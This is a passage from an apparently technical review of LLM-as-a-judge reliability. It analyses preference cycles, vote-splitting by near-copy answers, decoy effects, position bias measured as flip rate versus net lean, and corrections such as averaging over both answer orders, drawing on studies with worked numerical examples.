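
The shortage of ties probably explains part of the gap between 35% and 9%. A judge that almost always names a winner has to choose between equally good answers on some basis, and it can use tone. But separate scores are stable partly because a seven-point scale hides small differences, including real ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores took only about 20 different values, so the best candidates often tied. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly on 7,000 pairs, it nearly always named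 a winner, and this recovered useful information that the tied scores had hidden.

Whether direct comparison or separate scoring is more accurate therefore depends on the answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, checked both methods against human preferences. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with people 67% of the time in direct comparisons and 62% with separate scores. On pairs where one answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction, the figures were 68% and 78%. For the stronger GPT-4o, agreement on such pairs was only about 2 points lower in direct comparisons. Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that judges had written before choosing the wrong answer in a direct comparison, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with that answer.

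The figures of 35% and 9% come from only four open models, three features of style and, in the controlled test, one criterion. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models as judges, partly because these had a strong position bias and did not provide the probabilities needed to correct it. They also didn't test people, though they cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which both human and AI annotators gave ratings that conflicted with their rankings.

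### When scores and choices disagree

If separate scores and direct choices measured the same thing, the answer with the higher score would win the comparison. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard version, much as a developer samples several answers from one model during training.

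GPT-5 Chat was the most consistent of the 13 judges. Its choices matched its own scores on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones. For one version of DeepSeek V3, the figures were 53% and 20%. Random choices would match 50% of the time if there were no ties, so the low rates on hard pairs suggest that many got tied scores or verdicts and that the researchers counted these as disagreements. *TrustJudge* (2025) also found answers that had lower scores but won head to head. Its remedy includes reading a finer-grained score from the judge's probabilities, which reduced the conflict, so coarse scores are evidently part of the problem.

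Feng and colleagues suspect another cause, which they call situational preference: the judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had judges write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair. Verdicts changed 16% less often when the answers swapped places, and logical contradictions among the verdicts fell by 11%. The judge's criteria do seem to vary between pairs, but most of the inconsistency remained after they were fixed.

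### Cycles among three answers

The judge can also be inconsistent when it sees only two answers at a time. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them, because A would need a higher score than itself.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared answers from three models at a time and looked for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they appeared on 21% to 23% in both cases. Choosing each winner by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was close to chance.

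Position effects caused some of these cycles. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where order never changed its preference. Not all newer models do better. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

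A cycle doesn't require any single incoherent opinion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that mixing several coherent rankings can create one. Imagine a judge that looks sometimes at accuracy, sometimes at clarity and sometimes at completeness, each a third of the time:

- By accuracy, A is best, then B, then C.
- By clarity, B is best, then C, then A.
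- By completeness, C is best, then A, then B.

Over many comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle fits with Feng and colleagues' idea of shifting criteria. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), cycles were less common when each checklist criterion was scored separately than when the judge gave one overall verdict, but both methods often produced them once there were enough answers to compare.

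How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are used for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated in close pairs, which matter least for recovering a ranking. If so, inconsistency is less of a concern when ranking models of very different quality than when comparing answers sampled from one model, where close pairs are the norm. Even for rankings, the choice of opponent can matter. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rate against a fixed opponent, using each model as the opponent in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

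People aren't perfectly consistent here either. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators judge 50 of the questions. In the hard version, about 6.5 of the annotators' 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, compared with 4.1 to 8.9 for the AI judges. But different annotators judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while each AI judge's figure reflects only its own inconsistency. The comparison therefore can't show that individual people are as inconsistent as the models.

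### Swapping the third answer

The simplest way to test independence of irrelevant alternatives with real answers is to replace one answer in the set. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C to a prompt, then A, B and D, and counted how often the preference between A and B reversed. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several models' answers to each prompt.

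| Judge | Swapped answer last | Swapped answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B kept their places during each swap, so a change in their order can't explain the reversals. Swapping the third answer had a larger effect when it came first, perhaps because language models of this kind process text from left to right. A third answer that comes first can influence how the model processes A and B, whereas one that comes last can only influence the final comparison. Tripathi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

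The paper doesn't report how often the preference reverses when the same three answers appear twice, so some of the 7% to 17% reversal rate could be random variation. C and D were also whatever answers the dataset contained, so a reversal shows that the third answer matters, but not which kinds of third answer help or hurt each of the other two.

### Near-copies as third answers

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a third answer that was similar to one of the others. Eight inexpensive models each answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some of the models were closely related, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, or the 14B and 32B sizes of Qwen3, so their answers served as near-copies.

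The four judges were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, each from a different company. They made 138,400 judgements, each time picking the best of two or three answers by replying with one letter. Each set of three appeared in three orders, so every answer was in each position equally often.

Call the two related answers S1 and S2, and the answer from an unrelated model T. If S2 takes votes mostly from its twin, S1, the odds of T against S1 should rise. Bakshi and colleagues compared these odds with the odds in a set where an unrelated answer, U, replaces S2:

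δ = log [P(T) / P(S1)] with S1, S2 and T − log [P(T) / P(S1)] with S1, U and T.

Under independence, δ is zero. A positive value is a similarity effect. The comparison is between two sets of three answers, so it isn't affected by general changes in behaviour as the list gets longer. For the same reason, it can't test regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share.

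U acts as a placebo, and it should be about as strong as S2 because the strength of a third answer can change the odds between T and S1 even when similarity plays no part. For example, a hypothetical judge might pick a letter at random 30% of the time, which gives each of the three answers 10 percentage points, and otherwise follow Luce's rule, favouring T over S1 by 2 to 1. With a weak third answer, its non-random choices might be 60% T, 30% S1 and 10% for the third. After the random picks are included, T has 52% and S1 has 31%, so the odds are 1.68. With a strong third answer, the non-random choices might be 20%, 10% and 70%. T then has 24% and S1 has 17%, so the odds are 1.41. Bakshi and colleagues therefore chose a U that was about as strong as S2, based on the pairwise verdicts of two of the judges. They also ran a version with a randomly chosen U.

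With the matched placebo, the average δ was +0.10 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.16). δ was positive for all four judges, from +0.07 to +0.14, though the intervals for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included zero. The random placebo also gave +0.10.

This shift is small. If T and S1 would otherwise be equally likely to win, adding the measured 0.10 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.105 and gives T about 52.5% of the votes that go to either of them. The shift would be about seven times as large if all three answers were equally good, the third were an exact copy of S1, and the two copies split one answer's votes. T would then get half of all votes and each copy a quarter, raising the odds from 1 to 2, a δ of 0.69.

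### Why the effect shrinks within a prompt

The +0.10 figure comes from pooling votes across all prompts before calculating the odds. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within each prompt, then combined the results, the average fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear effect of +0.12. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 had slightly negative estimates that could easily be zero.

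Pooling can create an apparent similarity effect if related models are good at the same things. Suppose that half of the prompts are about coding and half about writing. On coding prompts, S1 and S2 each have a strength of 4. On writing prompts, they have a strength of 1. T and U always have a strength of 2. The judge follows Luce's rule exactly, so each answer's share is its strength divided by the total:

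| Third answer | Prompts | S1 | Third answer | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Coding | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| S2 | Writing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| S2 | All | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| U | Coding | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| U | Writing | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| U | All | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Whichever third answer is present, S1 is twice as likely to win as T on coding prompts, and half as likely on writing prompts. But when the prompts are pooled, the odds of T against S1 are 0.93 with U as the third answer and 1.08 with S2, which gives a δ of +0.15. This happens because S2 is strongest on the prompts where S1 gets most of its votes, so it takes more votes from S1 than from T.

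Something like this happened in the real data. A model's share of pairwise wins on a prompt tended to rise and fall with its relative's. The correlation was 0.35 between versions of one model and 0.27 between sizes of one model, compared with 0.09 between unrelated models. That fits the drop from +0.10 to +0.03, but it doesn't rule out a small genuine effect within prompts, especially for the two judges that showed one.

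The pooled effect, whatever its source, would show up in a ranking of models by total votes over many prompts. When a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt, only the within-prompt effect can distort the choice, and the evidence that this effect exists on average is weak.

### Human votes on related models

The same paper has human data, but from a different test. Chatbot Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't reveal what a third answer does. They can reveal whether one score per model predicts how often relatives beat each other. Bakshi and colleagues fitted 1.8 million votes with a modified Bradley–Terry model:

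log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company, so votes between related models were more decisive than expected from the models' scores. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their contests that had a winner, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

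Greater decisiveness and vote-splitting can have the same source. Suppose that the voter's impression of each answer is its true score plus some random variation, and that these variations are correlated for similar answers. In a direct contest, whatever the two answers share cancels out, leaving only the details in which they differ. If ρ is the correlation between relatives and unrelated models have none, then

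k = 1 / √(1 − ρ).

A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. When a third, unrelated answer is present, judges tend to favor or disfavor the two related answers together, so those two often take votes from each other.

The human result is fairly robust, although its size depends on whether ties are included. People called a tie more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%), and including ties lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.24. Similar wording predicted the effect better than similar meaning did, which suggests that voters may be responding to visible differences.

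The AI judges' two-answer verdicts allow a closer comparison with people. Bakshi and colleagues fitted these verdicts with a statistical model that allows for each judge's position habits and random picks, and whose parameter λ is 1/k when there are two answers. For versions of one model, the four estimates of λ imply multipliers between about 1.15 and 1.5, a range that includes the human multiplier of 1.37. For models of different sizes, two judges were more decisive than the scores imply and two were not. So at least for versions of one model, AI judges and people deviate from the one-score rule in the same direction and by similar amounts. However, the AI judges and the people judged different models, and the match doesn't show that the AI judges learned the pattern from people.

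There is less evidence on how a third answer affects people. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the choice and found a clear similarity effect only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the shift was +0.40, with a wide interval from 0.08 to 0.69. The shift was close to zero for other kinds of related models. With real answers, adding a third has a small and uncertain effect on both people and AI judges.

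### A pre-registered test with labels

A larger experiment used labels in place of answers. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Most tasks involved choosing the label that fits a customer's request, such as one of 77 reasons for contacting a bank. Because this is classification rather than grading, we can learn more from it about sensitivity to the list of options than about how models judge quality.

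For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the strongest wrong alternative, then added a third label. They ran every set of labels more than once to separate real shifts from random variation. In the main tasks, even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from random variation alone. These shifts went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

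The direction was clearer when the added label resembled an existing one. Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.099 (interval 0.073 to 0.124). An attraction effect would have helped the wrong label, so this result rules out attraction in this test and supports a similarity effect. But adding a label similar to the correct one did not detectably hurt the correct label (+0.008).

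One possible reason for this asymmetry is a general drift towards the correct label whenever the list grows, which Rajput and colleagues also saw with unrelated labels (+0.046). If similarity has equal and opposite effects in the two cases, the drift is the average of +0.099 and +0.008, or about +0.05, and the similarity effect is half their difference, also about 0.05, which is half the headline figure.

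Paraphrases had a stronger effect. On average, the correct label started with 66% of the votes and the wrong one with 34%. Under Luce's rule, adding an equally strong paraphrase of the wrong label should cut the correct label to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, so the paraphrase's votes came almost entirely from the original wording. But the paraphrase got only a third of the votes for the two wrong wordings, while an exact substitute would get half, so Jev treats a paraphrase as something between a new option and a duplicate.

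As in Tripathi and colleagues' swaps, position mattered. The similar wrong label shifted the log-odds by 0.18 when it came first and 0.10 when it came last, while the paraphrase shifted them by 0.57 when first and 0.36 when last. When the extra options were unrelated to the task, the typical shift also grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four options to about 1.0 with 255. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that the shift grew steadily in an open model too. That model's odds moved towards the correct label as the list grew, whereas Jev's moved against it on long lists of unrelated options, so the direction of the shift isn't general.

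Removing an answer has a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a survey question on how important family is, where a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which had almost no probability, could change these to 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

Rajput and colleagues nearly eliminated the dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. But the label with the highest "yes" score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. Pointwise judging has the same trade-off, because judging options one at a time keeps the other options from influencing the verdict but also loses information that comparing them could have revealed.

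### Why decoys attract and near-copies split votes

GPT-4 favoured the nurse who was better than a similar third candidate, the decoy, while the judges in these text experiments tended, if anything, to favour an answer less when a near-copy of it was present. Both experiments added something similar to one of the options. The main difference is that a decoy is clearly worse than its target, which isn't usually true of a near-copy.

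The points system for the nurses shows how much this can matter. The target has 3 years of one kind of experience and 6 of the other, and the competitor has 6 and 3. Add an exact copy of the target, and let tied candidates share the points for their places:

- The competitor gets 3 + 1 = 4 points.
- The target gets 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.
- The copy gets 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.

Adding an exact copy of the target gives neither candidate an advantage. If the copy has one year less of each kind of experience, it becomes a decoy that gives the target 5 points to the competitor's 4. The attraction effect occurs because the decoy is slightly but obviously worse than the target. Two related models rarely write answers where one is worse in every respect. One may explain a step better while the other has the better example, and the judge has no simple table that shows whether one answer is better on every count.

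A near-copy also has a real chance of winning. A judge that likes the approach of S1 will often like S2 as well, and only one of them can win. A decoy seldom wins, so it takes few votes from the other answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the similar labels in Jev's lists received only about 1% of the probability and still reduced their neighbour's share.

Numerical descriptions probably strengthen decoy effects too, as they do with people, but prose doesn't prevent attraction in models, because the earlier experiment on the credibility of medical pages used ordinary text and still found decoy effects. None of the experiments with near-copies or labels included a third option that was deliberately worse than one rival in every respect, so they don't show that decoys are harmless in real grading. The closest test is Bakshi and colleagues' sets with a larger and a smaller version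 of the same model, where the smaller one will often have written the weaker answer. For three of the four judges, the two versions still took votes mainly from each other. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the larger version instead gained votes from the unrelated answer, as expected from an attraction effect.

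## Experiments that change the order of answers

To test for a position effect, a researcher can ask a judge to choose between two answers, then swap their order and ask again. The answers themselves haven't changed, so the judge should choose the same one both times. This test needs no specially written decoys or near-copies, and researchers have run it on dozens of models.

### Two ways to measure a position effect

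Published results often seem to conflict because "position bias" can mean either the flip rate or the net lean. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict reverses when the two answers swap places. The net lean is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first, counted over both orders, is from one half.

Suppose the judge always names a winner. Let f be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and s the share on which it picks the second slot both times. On all other pairs it picks the same answer twice, so each slot wins once and these pairs add nothing to the lean. This gives

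flip rate = f + s

net lean = |f − s| / 2.

The lean can't exceed half the flip rate, and it can be zero even when the flip rate is high. A judge that chooses at random reverses its choice on half of the pairs but has no lean, while a judge that always picks the first answer reverses its choice on every pair and has the largest possible lean, 0.5.

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, provide a clear illustration. They gave judges 250 pairs of mathematical proofs meant for Lean, a system in which a program checks every step. One proof in each pair was correct and the other was not. Their accuracy figures imply the following split:

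| Judge | Same proof both times | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 35% | 0.08, to the first |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 23% | 30% | 53% | 0.04, to the second |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 14% | 86% | under 1% | 86% | 0.43, to the first |

GPT-4o changed its verdict more often than Claude Opus 4.5 when the order was swapped, but it favored one position less because its changes went in both directions, as random choices would. DeepSeek-Prover, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, nearly always picked the first proof. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so testing only one order would have greatly overstated or understated its accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 69.7%.

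The models' replies were sampled randomly to some extent, so some of these reversals would have happened without a swap. But this can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was 15 points more accurate when the correct proof came first.

### Results by model

The effects are usually smaller on ordinary answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026. They measured the lean on MT-Bench. In separate runs, they measured most judges' flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

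| Judge | Net lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | no data | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
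| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had the same lean, but Kimi reversed its judgments two and a half times as often on MT-Bench. Newer models don't always lean less. GPT-5.4 had a larger lean than GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. Qwen 3 8B's reported lean is twice the limit of 0.095, which is half its flip rate. Ties may explain this, because the limit holds only for a judge that always names a winner. If a judge calls a tie on 20% of pairs and otherwise treats the slots alike, the first slot wins 40% of the time, an apparent lean of 0.10 from one half. Ties could also hide a real lean towards the first slot. The flip rates are therefore a safer guide than small differences in lean.

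On the harder questions, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rates fell slightly. These two models were also the most accurate judges on the harder questions, so they may have found a clear winner in pairs that looked evenly matched to weaker judges.

Repeating a prompt without swapping the answers doesn't reveal a position effect. When Norman and colleagues did this, Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts, though it had the strongest lean toward one position of any model they tested. Repetition does help to interpret a high flip rate, because if a judge's verdicts also change on identical prompts, some of the flips come from inconsistency.

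Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length before giving a verdict may behave differently. None of the 21 models is newer than March 2026.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers. The shares of wins for the first and second slots differed by at most 4 percentage points. One of the five judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the second-largest lean in Norman and colleagues' comparison. A judge can call identical answers a tie, so this test doesn't show how order affects a choice between different answers. Soumik therefore distinguishes position bias on identical answers from position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the answers are swapped.

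### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

A lean of 0.041 suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 has only a mild position effect. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger one in *BayesJudge*. They asked three judges to compare pairs of summaries in both orders and reply with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. On 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and on one it chose whichever came first. The other 113 were less systematic.

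Zhang and colleagues also estimated the strength of each judge's slot preference. Their estimate implies that Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time when it named a winner. The figure is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model whose preference was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Part of the conflict disappears once we separate how often a judge reverses from the direction of its reversals. Without ties, the two measures are linked by

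net lean = flip rate × |share of reversals that favour the first slot − 1/2|.

Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate on MT-Bench was 12.3%. Even if every reversal had favoured the second slot, the lean would have been only 0.06. A lean of 0.041 would mean that about five in six reversals favoured the same slot. The reversals can therefore be nearly all one way while the lean stays small. (Norman and colleagues report the size of the lean without its direction, so their figure doesn't show which slot gained.)

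The rest of the conflict is real, because such a strong preference implies a reversal rate on the summaries far above 12.3%. If the 908 pairs came from the set of 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues analyse elsewhere in the paper, order affected about nine pairs in ten. The two studies used different material and different prompts. Summaries of one article tend to contain much the same facts, so many pairs may be close in quality, and the judge had to answer with one letter. Norman and colleagues' records include some written reasoning with each verdict. An experiment would have to vary the material and the prompt separately to show which matters more.

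### Reversals gather on close pairs

A judge's preference for one position changes the verdict only when it outweighs the difference the judge finds between the answers. Swapping the order should therefore reverse the verdict most often when the answers are close in quality.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* tests this with 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with grades. These ratings show how far apart the two texts in each pair are. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text after the order was swapped in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the figures were 9% and 46%. All six judges were more consistent when the texts were further apart, on both sets of texts.

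Gemma 3 4B reversed on 78% of the reading passages overall, always in favour of the first slot. Even so, the ranking built from its verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, about the same as for GPT-5.4-nano (0.69), which reversed on only 22%. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the slot preference gave no passage an advantage, and Gemma's verdicts on distant pairs were informative enough to recover most of the ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text type, consistency on distant pairs predicted the ranking's accuracy well (correlation 0.90), while the direction of the reversals hardly predicted it (0.13).

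The favoured slot can also change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed its choice, it favoured the first slot 97% of the time on the reading passages but only 3% of the time on the essays. Two Ministral models switched in the same way, while the two Gemma models mostly favoured the first slot on both tasks.

An average over mixed tasks can hide leans in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini reversed on 20% of the reading passages and 27% of the essays, so the formula gives a lean of about 0.09 towards the first slot on the passages and 0.13 towards the second on the essays. With equal numbers of passages and essays, the overall lean would be less than 0.02. MT-Bench covers several subjects, so GPT-5.4-mini's small lean of 0.013 there might also combine larger, opposite leans.

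These switches are also evidence that a judge doesn't just learn one human habit, such as favouring whatever it reads last. If the effect comes from human data, the habit must depend on the task.

### How human annotators compare

There is also some evidence of position effects in human annotators, but most of it is weaker than a swap test. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia collected to train reward models, in which several annotators compared two responses to each prompt. Overall, they preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. If each undecided task counts as half a win for each response, the net lean is about 0.03 towards Response 2, which would put the annotators in the less biased half of Norman and colleagues' judges.

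Most of the difference comes from weak preferences. Annotators called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. This resembles the AI judges' reversals on close pairs.

However, nobody swapped the responses, so the difference may have nothing to do with position. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The annotators also rated each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher rating more often by a similar margin (39.3% against 33.9%), so it may have been better more often. But the annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so order could have affected the ratings too.

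Wang and colleagues call the human effect small compared with position biases of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude judges from 2023. Those figures come from swap tests, and a judge can reverse its verdict on 25% of pairs when the answers are swapped without favouring either position overall. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much better the human annotators were.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a matched test. Crowd workers compared 750 pairs of answers in a study that copied the one given to models. The workers' choices followed the position they favoured more in 20% of cases, compared with 32% for Vicuna, a small open model from 2023.

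A person picking at random would choose the first slot in both orders 25% of the time, so the workers' 20% could come from uncertainty alone. Their net lean was at most 0.10. Koo and colleagues conclude that models were more biased than people on average, but GPT-4 was already an exception on this measure. It chose the first slot both times on 17% of pairs and the second on 6%, a lean of about 0.06.

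Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost. In a roughly similar test, Soumik gave AI judges identical answers, and they showed almost no preference. However, the judges could call a tie, whereas the interviewers had asked the shoppers which pair was best.

The human evidence weakly suggests that people prefer later options. Some AI judges do too on some tasks, but others favour the first option, or favour different positions depending on the material. Position effects in AI judges therefore don't consistently match the human pattern, even in direction.

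### Why averaging over both orders works

If the judge provides probabilities, a simple calculation can remove one kind of position effect exactly. Let q be the quality gap between answers A and B, r(A) − r(B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Let b be the slot effect, an amount added to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of A over B are then

with A first: q + b

with B first: q − b.

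The average of the judge's preference scores from the two orders is q, its preference for the answer itself. Half the difference between the scores is b, its preference for the slot. A single order gives only q + b, so we can't tell whether the judge preferred the answer or its position.

Suppose the quality gap is 0.4 and the slot effect is 1.0. With A first, the log-odds are 1.4 and A wins 80% of the time. With B first, they are −0.6 and A wins 35% of the time. The two log-odds average 0.4, which converts to 60%, the probability without any slot effect.

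The averaging has to use log-odds. The ordinary average of 80% and 35% is 58%, which is slightly closer to an even split than the correct 60%. The error grows with the slot effect. With a slot effect of 3.0, the two probabilities would be 97% and 7%, and their ordinary average would be 52% instead of 60%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, apply the same idea to longer lists. For K options, they ask the question K times, each time moving every option along one place and the last option to the front, so that every option occupies every slot once. If an option's log-score is its own value plus an amount for its slot, the slot amounts add up to the same total for every option and cancel out when the options are compared.

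The researchers tried this with 11 open models on two tasks, each of which required assigning a text to one of 20 categories. Reversing the list changed the answer for 33% of texts in both tasks before averaging, and for 14% and 18% afterwards. Accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points. The slot effect isn't purely additive, since averaging would then have eliminated the remaining changes. The model may react to the order of neighbouring options, which rotating the list mostly preserves but reversing it flips.

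With two options, averaging over both orders always brings the flip rate to zero, because a swap only exchanges the two prompts that go into the average. The averaged verdict can still be biased. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a long answer when it comes first, but only 0.5 to those of a short one. Averaging leaves the long answer with an unearned advantage of (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which no swap test on the averaged verdict could detect.

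### What gets lost when reversals become ties

Many commercial models don't output their probabilities, so developers often use a cruder rule. They accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. In the worked example, the judge is more likely to pick whichever answer comes first. The rule would therefore usually give a tie or, less often, pick A or B by chance, and it would discard the information that A is slightly better.

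How much the tie rule lowers a judge's accuracy depends on whether a tie can be correct. Suppose one answer in every pair is correct and the judge always names a winner. Let c be the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders. When its choice flips with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy in a single order is c plus half the flip rate. The tie rule counts the flipped pairs as ties, which are always wrong here, so accuracy drops by half the flip rate, to c.

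Soumik tested the rule on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o, from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. It also fell for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

On MT-Bench, where people sometimes called ties too, the rule slightly improved agreement with human verdicts for all five judges. The gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. Recording a tie is therefore reasonable when many answers are about equally good or when a person will review the tied cases, but it is a poor choice when one answer is known to be right.

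A similar rule can make direct comparison look worse than scoring each answer separately. Ulusan and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 60%, compared with 70% when it scored each proof alone. Its average comparison accuracy over the two orders was 77%.

Reducing the number of reversals avoids much of this loss. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, the tie rule produced ties on 32.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4 with a minimal prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Writing a justification seems to have weakened a context effect here, rather than strengthening it as Simonson's theory about people might suggest, although the new prompt also added the criteria. But for Llama 3.3 70B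 on LLMBar, combining the longer prompt with the tie rule lowered accuracy to 53.5%, which was worse than the tie rule alone.

### Many items in one prompt

Order also matters when a judge scores many unrelated items in one prompt. Developers sometimes batch dozens of items this way because repeating long instructions for each one is expensive. They want the judge to assess each item on its own (pointwise judging), but it sees the other items and the verdicts it has already written.

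In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much this changes the verdicts. They tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: detecting harmful comments, grading short student answers and estimating the star ratings of reviews. The models judged 2,000 items per task, both one at a time and in random batches of 25.

In one example, a student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is within its range of tolerance, which matched the reference answer. One model graded the answer correct when it was alone, partly correct in two of the random batches and correct in a third, with high confidence each time. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items did not change the grade within a batch.

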